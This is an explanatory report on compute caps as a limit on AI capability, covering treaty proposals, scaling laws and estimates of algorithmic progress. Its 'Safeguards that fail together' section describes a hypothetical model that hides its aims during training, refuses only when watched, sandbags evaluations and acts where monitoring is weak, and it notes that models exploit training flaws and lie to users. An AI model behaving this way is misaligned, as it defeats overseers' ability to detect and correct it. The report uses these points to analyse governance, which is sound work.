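# Compute caps as a behavior-independent limit on dangerous AI capability

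## What a compute cap limits and why it does not depend on the AI's behavior

A compute cap is a hard limit on how much computation ("compute") may go into an AI system, or on how fast or at what scale the system may run. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted several such caps, most as part of an international agreement to stop anyone from building AI that humans could not control. Caps are appealing because an inspector can count operations without trusting or understanding the system. But the case for them also depends on a much less obvious claim, that limiting operations limits what the system can do.

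### What there is to count

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior comes from billions of adjustable numbers (called parameters or weights) rather than from rules written by an engineer. Developers set these numbers through training. In pre-training, the first large stage, a huge body of general data is run through the network and the weights are automatically adjusted in small steps. Post-training then trains the model to reason, use tools and behave acceptably. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task.

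Computing work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP (a 3 followed by 24 zeros), according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). FLOP/s, with a slash, measures speed in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total number of operations to the distance a car has traveled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

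For hardware the usual yardstick is the H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. A single chip running at that rate would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations. The general sum is simple:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

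Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. They assume an 8-bit number format, which doubles the chips' peak speed, and that the chips achieve half of that peak in practice, so the two adjustments cancel. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw roughly 10 megawatts of power.

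A training run performs an enormous number of operations over a few weeks or months, usually on one supercomputer. A single request to the finished model uses far fewer, but a popular model answers so many requests that the total for inference can exceed the total for training by several orders of magnitude, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out. A cap on training does not limit the operations used for inference. Proposals that cover inference tend to limit the rate of computation, in FLOP/s, because a model in service has no set end point at which to add up its operations.

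### Caps and thresholds

A compute cap prohibits using more than a set amount of compute, or physically prevents it. A compute threshold lets developers exceed the set amount but gives them duties, such as reporting or testing, when they do. Existing laws set thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer then has to evaluate the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and requires developers above it to publish safety documentation. As enacted, neither law limits how much compute a developer may use to train a model.

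Legal compute thresholds have been unstable. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first one in force anywhere, and President Trump revoked the order on taking office. California's legislature passed an earlier bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. In Europe, the Commission may revise the threshold without a full vote of Parliament. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) presents this flexibility as a model.

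Compute has to be a better measure of danger for a cap than for a threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends compute as a filter, a simple first test that picks out the models worth a closer look. A filter can be crude because an evaluation comes after it. A cap may have no evaluation after it, in which case a large but harmless model stays forbidden and a small but dangerous one is allowed. So evidence that justifies a threshold does not automatically justify a cap at the same number.

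Caps also differ in what they apply to. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes FLOP caps, which restrict total operations, from hardware caps, which restrict hardware capacity. Its FLOP cap limits the operations an actor can use over a period, and could reset at regular intervals. Most treaty proposals instead limit each training run. FLOP caps and hardware caps reinforce each other because a large number of operations takes impractically long on small enough hardware, as with the 16 chips that need two years.

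### The proposed numbers

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is one of the earliest full drafts of a compute cap treaty. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a likely cause of human extinction, published their draft agreement two years later. Koopmanschap and Barten list the cap levels in several other proposals, including physicist Anthony Aguirre's and *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and others.

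| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Processing speed prohibited above | Licensing, monitoring or registration above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (an example) | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | no figure | 10^21 FLOP |
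| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training of older models | no figure | 10^22 FLOP; clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents |

The word "threshold" in these drafts can mislead. Miotti's "Moratorium Threshold" and the "Strict Threshold" of Scher and colleagues are both caps in the sense used here, because they prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, Scher and colleagues would require not just reporting but written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and either side could refuse.

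The strictest prohibition on training sets its compute threshold a thousand times lower than the loosest, and Miotti's name is on both. The reasons behind the numbers partly explain the spread.

Aguirre proposed a training cap of 10^27 FLOP, more compute than any model had used at the time. The cap would have left existing systems legal but blocked a large further increase in training compute, in order to prevent runaway superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). His limit of 10^20 FLOP/s for running models corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, so it also allows very large installations.

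Miotti bases the 2023 treaty on the idea that compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities. This justifies measuring compute, but would support a threshold of 10^23 or 10^25 about as well as 10^24. The treaty acknowledges that its thresholds are imperfect and requires the parties to review them at least once a year, on the expectation that dangerous systems will need less compute as methods improve.

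Koopmanschap and Barten list Al Ramiah and colleagues' figure of 10^25 FLOP as a prohibition. In the original passage, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as the sort of initial ceiling that regulatory proposals cite, and crossing it would bring closer scrutiny. They do want a halt above some level, but they focus on how to choose and revise that level, through an expert panel that lowers it whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute.

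Scher and colleagues give the most detailed reasons. They choose a cautious limit because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. The 10^24 line is a little below the compute of several models that were near the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). They judge it to be below the danger level for the algorithms of the day, with some room for better algorithms later. Practical concerns decide the lower lines. A hobbyist would not cross 10^22 FLOP by accident, few private individuals own more than 16 H100s, and a cluster already becomes hard to find below about 100 chips. The separate limit of 10^23 on post-training exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of those are open-weight models, whose parameters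 anyone can download. A treaty cannot recall copies already downloaded, but it can try to stop large upgrades to them.

### Safeguards that fail together

Developers already use several methods to keep a model from doing harm. Alignment training rewards the conduct they want, including refusing dangerous requests. Before release, testers run evaluations, sets of tasks that probe for abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon. After release, people or software monitor the model's outputs for signs of trouble.

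Whether four layers of safeguards provide four independent protections depends on why each layer would fail. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one shared cause disables several safeguards at once. For example, three backup pumps protect a plant against a broken pump, but not against a power line failure if all three draw on the same line.

In AI, the four layers of safeguards (training, refusals, evaluations and monitoring) all depend on the model's behavior. Suppose a model has acquired aims that its developers did not intend, and can often tell when it is being observed. During training it gives the answers that earn reward, so training leaves those aims in place. It refuses the requests it should refuse as long as somebody is checking. It hides its capabilities during evaluations, and once deployed it acts on its aims only where monitoring is weak. None of the four layers detects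 the problem, and their agreement makes the developers more confident than any single result would have.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four layers misses one dangerous model in ten. If the misses are independent, all four layers miss the same model once in 10,000 cases. But if 2 percent of dangerous models can deceive every layer, the chance of a complete miss rises to slightly over 2 percent, about two hundred times higher. A fifth layer of the same kind would hardly change it.

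The shared cause can also be developers misunderstanding what they have built, even without deception. Scher and colleagues stress that a network's workings are effectively opaque, so no one can predict with certainty how a model will act in situations unlike its training. They also note that users already get around refusals with fairly simple tricks, and that models exploit flaws in their training tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Al Ramiah and colleagues object to using evaluations as the main trigger for a halt for a related reason, because tests for dangerous abilities miss failure modes that nobody has thought of. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities directly, but they fall back on compute because no one can confidently forecast, before a training run, what the resulting model will be able to do.

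A count of operations does not have this weakness, because a training run uses the same number of operations whether the model turns out honest, deceptive or puzzling. In the made-up example, a cap that blocked half of all dangerous models regardless of their honesty would halve that 2 percent, which no number of additional behavioral tests could do. A cap would also fail sometimes, for example because chips were smuggled or the level was badly chosen. A layered defense can tolerate these failures as long as their causes differ from those that make behavioral tests fail.

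### Three claims in one

Someone who calls a compute cap behavior-independent may be making up to three claims: that the compute count does not depend on what the AI does, that enforcement does not depend on what the AI does, and that the count limits capability. Advocates need all three to be true, and the quality of the evidence differs for each.

The compute count is the best-supported part of the argument. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists among the advantages of training compute that it is objective, that developers can estimate it before a run, and that others can verify it afterwards. The remaining disagreements are about what to count and how. Published estimates commonly cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU's rule also includes fine-tuning (a form of post-training) and the generation of synthetic training data. Definitions also differ on number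 formats. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, while Scher and colleagues use either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher, so that a developer gains nothing by switching to lower-precision numbers. A careless definition would leave loopholes for companies to exploit, but the model's aims would not affect the total.

Enforcement is less secure because reading a compute count and acting on it both involve software and people, which a capable AI system might attack or mislead. A ban on a training run reduces this risk by taking effect before the model exists. This is part of why Scher and colleagues want to halt before anyone has trained a dangerous system, since afterwards governments would also have to control inference, by more invasive means. The protection is incomplete, because a partly trained model exists late in a run and older models exist throughout.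 A limit on running speed lacks this advantage, because the restricted system is already running. Whether controls inside the chips could hold against such a system depends on hardware security, which FLOP counts don't measure.

Human evasion is a separate problem. A lower cap gives a larger safety margin but is harder to enforce, because breaking it takes less hardware. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 100 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a facility of that size fits inside a 12-meter shipping container and has no cooling equipment that would make it stand out from the air. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in the same time takes 100,000 H100s, and a site that large is difficult to hide. They conclude that outside observers can find most facilities down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners don't try to hide them, and that detection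 becomes much harder below that size. This estimate rests on a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may well do better, and sales records and informants would also help.

The bound on capability is an empirical claim about how AI works. It relies on scaling laws, the observed regularities that link more training compute to better performance, and the drafters do not treat it as settled. All the proposals allow for lowering the limit as algorithms improve. Miotti's treaty also bans human-level AI outright, regardless of the compute used, and Scher and colleagues add a ban on research into better training methods because they expect capabilities would otherwise keep growing under a fixed cap.

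Setting the cap is a further difficulty, because somebody has to decide that models trained with less compute are safe enough, and the evidence for that comes from observing models. Scher and colleagues leave training below 10^22 FLOP unmonitored partly because models of that size have so far appeared innocuous. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have their panel recalibrate the ceiling using broad capability evaluations, plus a substantial margin because the tests are imprecise. If models can hide abilities from evaluators, or have abilities that no one thought to test, the ceiling will be too high, and counting every operation correctly will not reveal the mistake. Both groups recommend a wide margin, which reduces this risk, but deciding how wide it should be also depends on knowing what models can do.

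## How a limit on operations is supposed to become a limit on capability

The case for a compute cap rests on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Developers use them to plan runs that are too expensive to repeat, and for this they only need to know what a given amount of compute can achieve with current methods. The case for a cap needs a much stronger claim about everything that anyone could do with that much compute, including with methods nobody has tried yet.

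### From operations to loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in pre-training it repeatedly predicts the next token. Its loss measures how poor these predictions are, and is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Two quantities largely determine the compute for such a run: N, the number of parameters, and D, the number of training tokens. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The total is therefore

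C ≈ 6ND

A cap limits C, which leaves a choice between a large model that sees little text and a small one that sees a lot. To find the best split, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted the final loss with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model is trained on more text. With C fixed, raising N lowers D, so the second term falls while the third rises, and the loss is lowest at an intermediate N. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that if α and β are about equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes with the budget. The ratio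 is 20 when both exponents are near 0.35 and B is about 2.85 times A. Researchers call this result Chinchilla scaling, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test it.

With 20 tokens per parameter, a cap of 10^24 FLOP gives

10^24 = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

so N is about 91 billion parameters and D about 1.8 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues list optimal sizes for several budgets, and interpolating between their entries gives about 88 billion, so the rule of thumb is close.

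A developer under the cap could still choose a very different ratio of training tokens to parameters. Twenty to one gives the lowest loss for the training compute, but a smaller model is cheaper to run, so developers who expect many users often train a small model on far more tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). By the formula, this took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is still under the cap. The best ratio also depends on the data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites evidence that it is lower for higher-quality text.

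For models with the best split, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use the formula

L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

The loss is about 0.20 above the floor of 1.7 at 10^24 FLOP, the strictest general training cap proposed so far, and about 0.07 above it at 10^27 FLOP, the loosest. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the remaining gap. Both values are extrapolations well beyond the runs that Hoffmann and colleagues used for their fit.

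### From loss to capability

A difference of 0.13 in loss is hard to interpret on its own, because the loss is an average over all tokens and an important skill may affect very few of them. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of elementary arithmetic, where a model has to learn the rules to predict a small set of tokens. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and learning arithmetic lowers the loss on those tokens by 3, the average loss falls by only 0.0003.

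Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though in several cases performance recovered with still more scale. Other abilities seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, partly because many tests count only answers that are exactly right. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

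Hooker (2024) is more skeptical in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that researchers have established scaling laws only for the loss on test text, and that results for practical tasks are mixed. Code generation has improved fairly predictably across a ten-billion-fold range of compute, but other abilities have scaled erratically. Many published laws also rest on fewer than 100 models. Governments therefore have no reliable curve for estimating how much training compute it takes to produce a model that can help design a pathogen.

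### The missing lower bound

Better curves would not be enough, however. For any capability K, let M(K) be the smallest amount of training compute with which any method could produce it. A cap at C excludes K only if M(K) is greater than C. A scaling law gives the cost of K by a known method, which we can call S(K). Since the known method is only one of the possible ones, all that follows is

M(K) ≤ S(K)

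Scaling curves give an upper bound on the minimum compute needed to reach a capability, but setting a cap requires a lower bound. If the cap C lies between the true minimum M(K) and the scaling-curve estimate S(K), capability K will appear out of reach on the scaling curves, but a developer with a better method can reach it without exceeding the cap.

New discoveries can only lower S(K). If one model built with little compute has the capability, the compute required is at most what its developer used. Failed attempts to achieve it with less compute are evidence that doing so is hard, but they do not rule out success by another method.

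An early scaling law, published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Developers built very large models on relatively little data, including DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 percent. Earlier, 73 forecasters had predicted that the best model would score 63.4 percent in June 2023, over a year after Chinchilla came out.

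A regulator who had capped training at Gopher's compute because Gopher's abilities seemed acceptable would also have allowed Chinchilla, which was more capable. The improvement came mainly from a different split between parameters (N) and training tokens (D), not from a new kind of network. The newer scaling law may also need revision, because Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale and saw signs of curvature, which suggest that the best models for a given amount of compute may be smaller still.

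Taken literally, M(K) is close to zero for every capability, because a trained model is a list of numbers, and a program that wrote out the right numbers would do hardly any computing. But nobody could write that program without already having the model. A useful lower bound therefore has to concern the least compute needed by any method somebody could actually find, so setting one partly involves forecasting research.

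Engineers do compute such bounds in cryptography. A 128-bit key is one of 2^128 possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried 10^18 keys every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, and longer keys would increase that time. Even this calculation assumes that an attacker has no faster method than trying the keys one by one. Nobody has proved this for the ciphers in everyday use. People trust them because experts have looked for a faster method for many years without finding a practical one.

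AI developers also look for shortcuts, but they keep finding them, quickly enough that every serious proposal for a cap accounts for them. The task is also less well defined than finding a key, because no definition of "dangerous capability" is exact enough for anyone to count the steps it requires.

### The human brain as a test

Human learning offers a rough check on how little computation AI training could require. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher labels a rough research note, puts the learning of a human lifetime at 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above that same level. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) attributes the figure to a 2021 estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

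*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that about 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to replicate the brain's competence in a brain-like way. This is about the speed of one H100, so a brain or an H100 would take about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations.

If that is right, M(K) is at most about 10^24 FLOP for what people learn to do by their early thirties. At least one learning process would reach human-level ability within the strictest cap, but it would still be unclear whether engineers can find a comparable one.

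Forethought also estimates that software could improve by about 12 more orders of magnitude. The estimate starts from a hypothetical successor to GPT-4 trained with 10^29 FLOP. Assuming each operation in that model is as useful as one in a brain, its training would use 100,000 times more compute than a human lifetime, so matching the brain's efficiency would save five orders of magnitude. Forethought then adds four to ten more for improving on the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and biological constraints limited evolution. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

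So the 12 orders of magnitude are subtracted from 10^29 FLOP, not 10^24. Even so, they would reduce the compute needed for the hypothetical model to about 10^17 FLOP, which a single H100 at its rated speed performs in under two minutes. With the low estimate of 9, the model would need 10^20 FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring training. These estimates are guesses about what physics permits, not predictions of what anyone will achieve, and Forethought sets aside human constraints on progress.

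Almost every step in the comparison is open to dispute. Brains do not perform floating-point arithmetic, so the conversion depends on what counts as one operation. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* explains that one could count an operation each time a neuron or a connection might fire, or estimate the compute needed to model the brain's dynamics cell by cell. The result's usefulness for AI is also uncertain. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from Carlsmith's figure to estimate the compute needed to run AI on the hardest tasks. It raises that figure by one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is so efficient, then allows for an error of two orders of magnitude in either direction.

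*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) argues that the lower estimates by Cotra and Carlsmith are too low, and puts thirty years of human-scale learning at about 10^30 FLOP, a million times higher. If this is correct, human learning takes more compute than any proposed cap allows, and the brain gives no reason to think any of the caps is too loose. The two sides also disagree about whether people learn from little data or a lot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the Chinchilla rule to the brain and finds that a lifetime supplies about 10,000 times less data than would be optimal. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* counts raw sensory signals, at about 10^8 bits per second, and gets a training set 10,000 times larger than the one in a scaling study by the chip company Cerebras.

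The lifetime figure also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain's initial wiring over hundreds of millions of years. AI developers have to find a substitute for that wiring through research. But once someone finds one, later training runs can use it without repeating the research, and a cap on single runs would not count that research.

Brain-based estimates span a factor of a million, so they cannot establish whether 10^24 FLOP is enough for human-level AI. But they do make 10^24 hard to defend as a proven lower bound, and Scher and colleagues do not claim that it is one. They expect models trained at their limit to be more capable, potentially much more, by the time an agreement could take effect.

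### Diminishing returns

The flattening of the loss curve raises a separate difficulty. Gundlach and colleagues compare a leading developer, whose spending grows every year, with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Both start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. In their model, hardware delivers 1.4 times more operations per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times more, so the meek developer's effective compute grows about 3.9 times a year. The leader gets the same gains and also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year, for a total of about 14. The difference in loss after t years is

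1070 × (3.9^t × 10^20)^−0.155 − 1070 × (14^t × 10^20)^−0.155

The gap grows to about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to about 0.09 by year ten, although the leader by then spends more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer. Both are approaching the same floor of 1.7, and the leader has almost reached it.

A developer under a compute cap is in a similar position, except that the cap fixes its number of operations, whereas the meek developer's budget is fixed in dollars. Cheaper hardware would therefore not help the capped developer, leaving only the gains from algorithms. It would still catch up with an uncapped developer, but more slowly than in the original model. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restricting total compute may not keep frontier capabilities from becoming ubiquitous, and they suggest also regulating data, algorithms and research breakthroughs.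 They call the years when the gap is large a "governance window", in which regulators can concentrate on a few large developers.

This argument holds only if everyone trains on the same fixed distribution of text to predict the next token, and if loss keeps tracking the abilities that matter. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their model applies to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or to synthetic data, which can teach skills absent from human text. This is a large exception, because developers now rely on both. Competition is another exception, because a tiny advantage in skill can decide who wins a game or a conflict.

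How long the leader stays ahead also depends on the task and on the scaling-law exponent. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a model completes a multi-step task only if it gets every step right, so a model that gets 80 percent of single steps right completes only 33 percent of five-step tasks. The leader stays ahead for longer on such tasks. With the 2020 scaling law's exponent of 0.057, the gap peaks only after about ten years.

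Two models can be distinguishable even when the gap between them is small. At the ten-year gap of 0.09, an ideal observer who accepts a 5 percent chance of error would need only about 30 tokens to tell which model predicts better, according to a formula in the same paper.

The data so far do not settle the matter. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best scores among commercial models in a fixed range of user prices were converging on those of the best models overall. But when they used the number of parameters as a stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing, and they call this evidence inconclusive. The convergence at fixed prices could come from cheaper inference, which a cap on training would not affect.

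### A filter or a guarantee

Heim and Koessler defend compute more modestly, as a first filter. Compute tracks cost. They estimate chip rental at about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, so a threshold at those levels spares most small firms. Developers also cannot easily get around the threshold, because with a given architecture and training algorithm, using less compute produces a weaker model. They still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and would not use it alone to determine which safety measures a developer must finally adopt.

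Hooker objects even to the filter, arguing that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 operations and that the relation between compute and risk changes too fast for a fixed number. She points out that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. She also notes that the best score among models of up to 13 billion parameters on one public leaderboard roughly doubled in two years, from 39 to 77 percent.

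These comparisons are weaker than they look because they concern model size rather than training compute. Llama 3 8B was trained on 1,900 tokens per parameter, so it took more compute than Chinchilla, which is almost nine times larger. Some of Hooker's evidence therefore counts against parameters as a measure, and only partly against compute. Her biology example bears more directly on compute. The 2023 US executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and a model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without clearly being riskier than its predecessors.

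Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's critique lacks nuance about what compute thresholds are for. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus in the literature. Some researchers support compute thresholds, some reject them, and others would accept them only in combination with closer measures of risk. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls it problematic to assume that the EU's threshold separates high-risk from lower-risk systems or will stay useful. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter argue in a joint article that training compute has become a steadily worse proxy for capabilities, in part because training for reasoning gives unusually large gains per operation. They still expect frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most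 compute, and a threshold used as a filter depends mainly on that.

A filter can tolerate some harmless models above the line and some dangerous ones below it, because other checks exist. Hooker's point about erratic scaling still matters, since it makes both errors more common. The number of models above the line could also overwhelm regulators. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Hooker would solve this with a moving threshold that selects the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models on an index of several measures. That could work well for allocating inspectors, but a cap defined this way would permit increasingly dangerous models as the field advanced.

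A single dangerous model below the compute threshold is enough to refute a guarantee. The missing lower bound and the brain comparison are therefore serious objections to using the threshold as a guarantee, but not to using it as a filter. Heim and Koessler's point about evasion does not carry over to a guarantee, because it applies to a fixed algorithm and a guarantee has to cover algorithms that do not exist yet. The argument about meek models affects both uses, because as the gap narrows, models below the threshold become more like those above it.

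One of Hooker's objections is that two models with the same training compute get the same risk rating even if only one of them has had safety training. This objection applies to a filter but not to a cap, because advocates of a cap want a limit that does not depend on how a model behaves.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes graded access to AI systems, with training compute setting "a floor, not a ceiling". High compute can move a system into a stricter tier, but low compute cannot move it out of a tier that its test results call for. A compute cap without tests cannot follow this rule. *Small models, big threats* (2026), which examines the dangers of models trained with little compute, describes compute alone as an increasingly limited proxy for risk.

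Heim and Koessler's advice on strictness also weighs against a cap. They would attach only inexpensive, provisional duties to a crude measure and, other things being equal, would raise the threshold as the duties become stricter. Scher and colleagues attach the strictest duty possible, a ban, at a tenth of the level at which the EU asks for evaluations. They disagree mostly about which kind of mistake is worse. Heim and Koessler want to avoid burdening harmless models, whereas Scher and colleagues would rather ban many harmless models than miss a dangerous one. For Scher and colleagues, a cap can be worth having without a guarantee, as long as it makes a dangerous training run much less likely. How long it does so depends on how quickly the amount of compute known to be needed for dangerous capabilities falls toward the cap.

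## How better algorithms raise what a fixed amount of compute can produce

A fixed cap could stay useful for about one year or for many, depending on how fast researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of twenty.

### Effective compute

Researchers describe these gains in terms of effective compute:

E = C × A(t)

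C is the number of operations a training run performs, and A(t) is algorithmic efficiency at time t, relative to a reference date when A = 1. Effective compute, E = A(t) × C, is the number of operations needed to produce the same model with the methods of the reference date. If A has risen to 10, a run of 10^24 FLOP produces a model that would have taken 10^25 FLOP with those older methods. A cap holds C fixed, so E grows as fast as A does.

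A also includes gains from better training data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, a researcher there who worked on several of the main estimates, prefers the term "software progress" for this reason.

Nobody can observe A directly. The simplest way to estimate it is to find two models from different dates with the same test score and divide the older model's training compute by the newer one's. Another way is to compare models with equal compute and convert the difference in score into compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on the MMLU exam. Ho calculates from this pair that efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 5 per year.

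### The competing estimates

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the best-known estimate, which is that better algorithms make a fixed amount of compute about 3 times as effective each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. In the paper, Ho and others fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training, and its data end before the first reasoning models. With updated data, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. Ho also concedes that the method wrongly treated all developers as having equally good algorithms at any given date. Parker Whitfill argues that this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

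Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6 times a year. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, and assumed that

score = k × ln C + b

Here k is the gain in score from more compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that the same developer trained with the same recipe. Only three model families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. Using that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

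Small errors in k have large effects on the estimate because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Estimating k from only the LLaMA 2 family gives about 4 times a year, using only LLaMA 3.1 gives about 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Other choices matter less. Tracking the models with the best algorithms for their date, instead of those with the highest scores, gives about 9 times a year, and including distilled models gives about 5.

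The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher, one of the drafters of the 10^24 cap, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of about a dozen levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, he took the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less compute than any model before them, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold each year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average. Scher expected a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

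The method is sensitive to unusual models. At one score level, the compute required appeared to fall about 30,000-fold a year, partly because the first model to reach that level, xAI's Grok 3, had used far more compute than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out about a week later. That gap was too large to come from a week of better algorithms. Dropping single models did not remove the overall pattern, though, and a comparison of two Chinese models points the same way. Qwen3-30B-A3B took roughly a tenth of the compute of Qwen2.5-72B, came out 7.5 months later and scored higher, which corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 40-fold a year. Some of the newer model's lead comes from training to reason at length before it answers, but the two base models, which lack that training, also had very close scores.

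In the discussion under Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that developers tune newer models to the benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data, both of which would make progress look faster than it is. The critic still thought 3× a year was too low for catch-up progress. Scher and the critic each forecast how much compute it would take, a year later, to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model trained with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher's central forecast was 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP and the critic's was 3 × 10^23. Both therefore expected that, within a year, developers could stay under the strictest proposed cap and still match a model whose training compute was well above it.

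Ho's best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence shoddy but thinks a severalfold yearly gain is likely, because different approaches are all consistent with it. The approaches are not fully independent, since Ho worked on two of the estimates and Scher relied on Epoch AI's compute figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also argues that three well-known estimates of three- to fourfold a year agree only by accident, because two are for training efficiency and the third is for the efficiency of running a model.

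### Catching up and moving the frontier

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to reproduce a capability some model already has. Frontier progress is the contribution of better algorithms to capabilities no model has had before.

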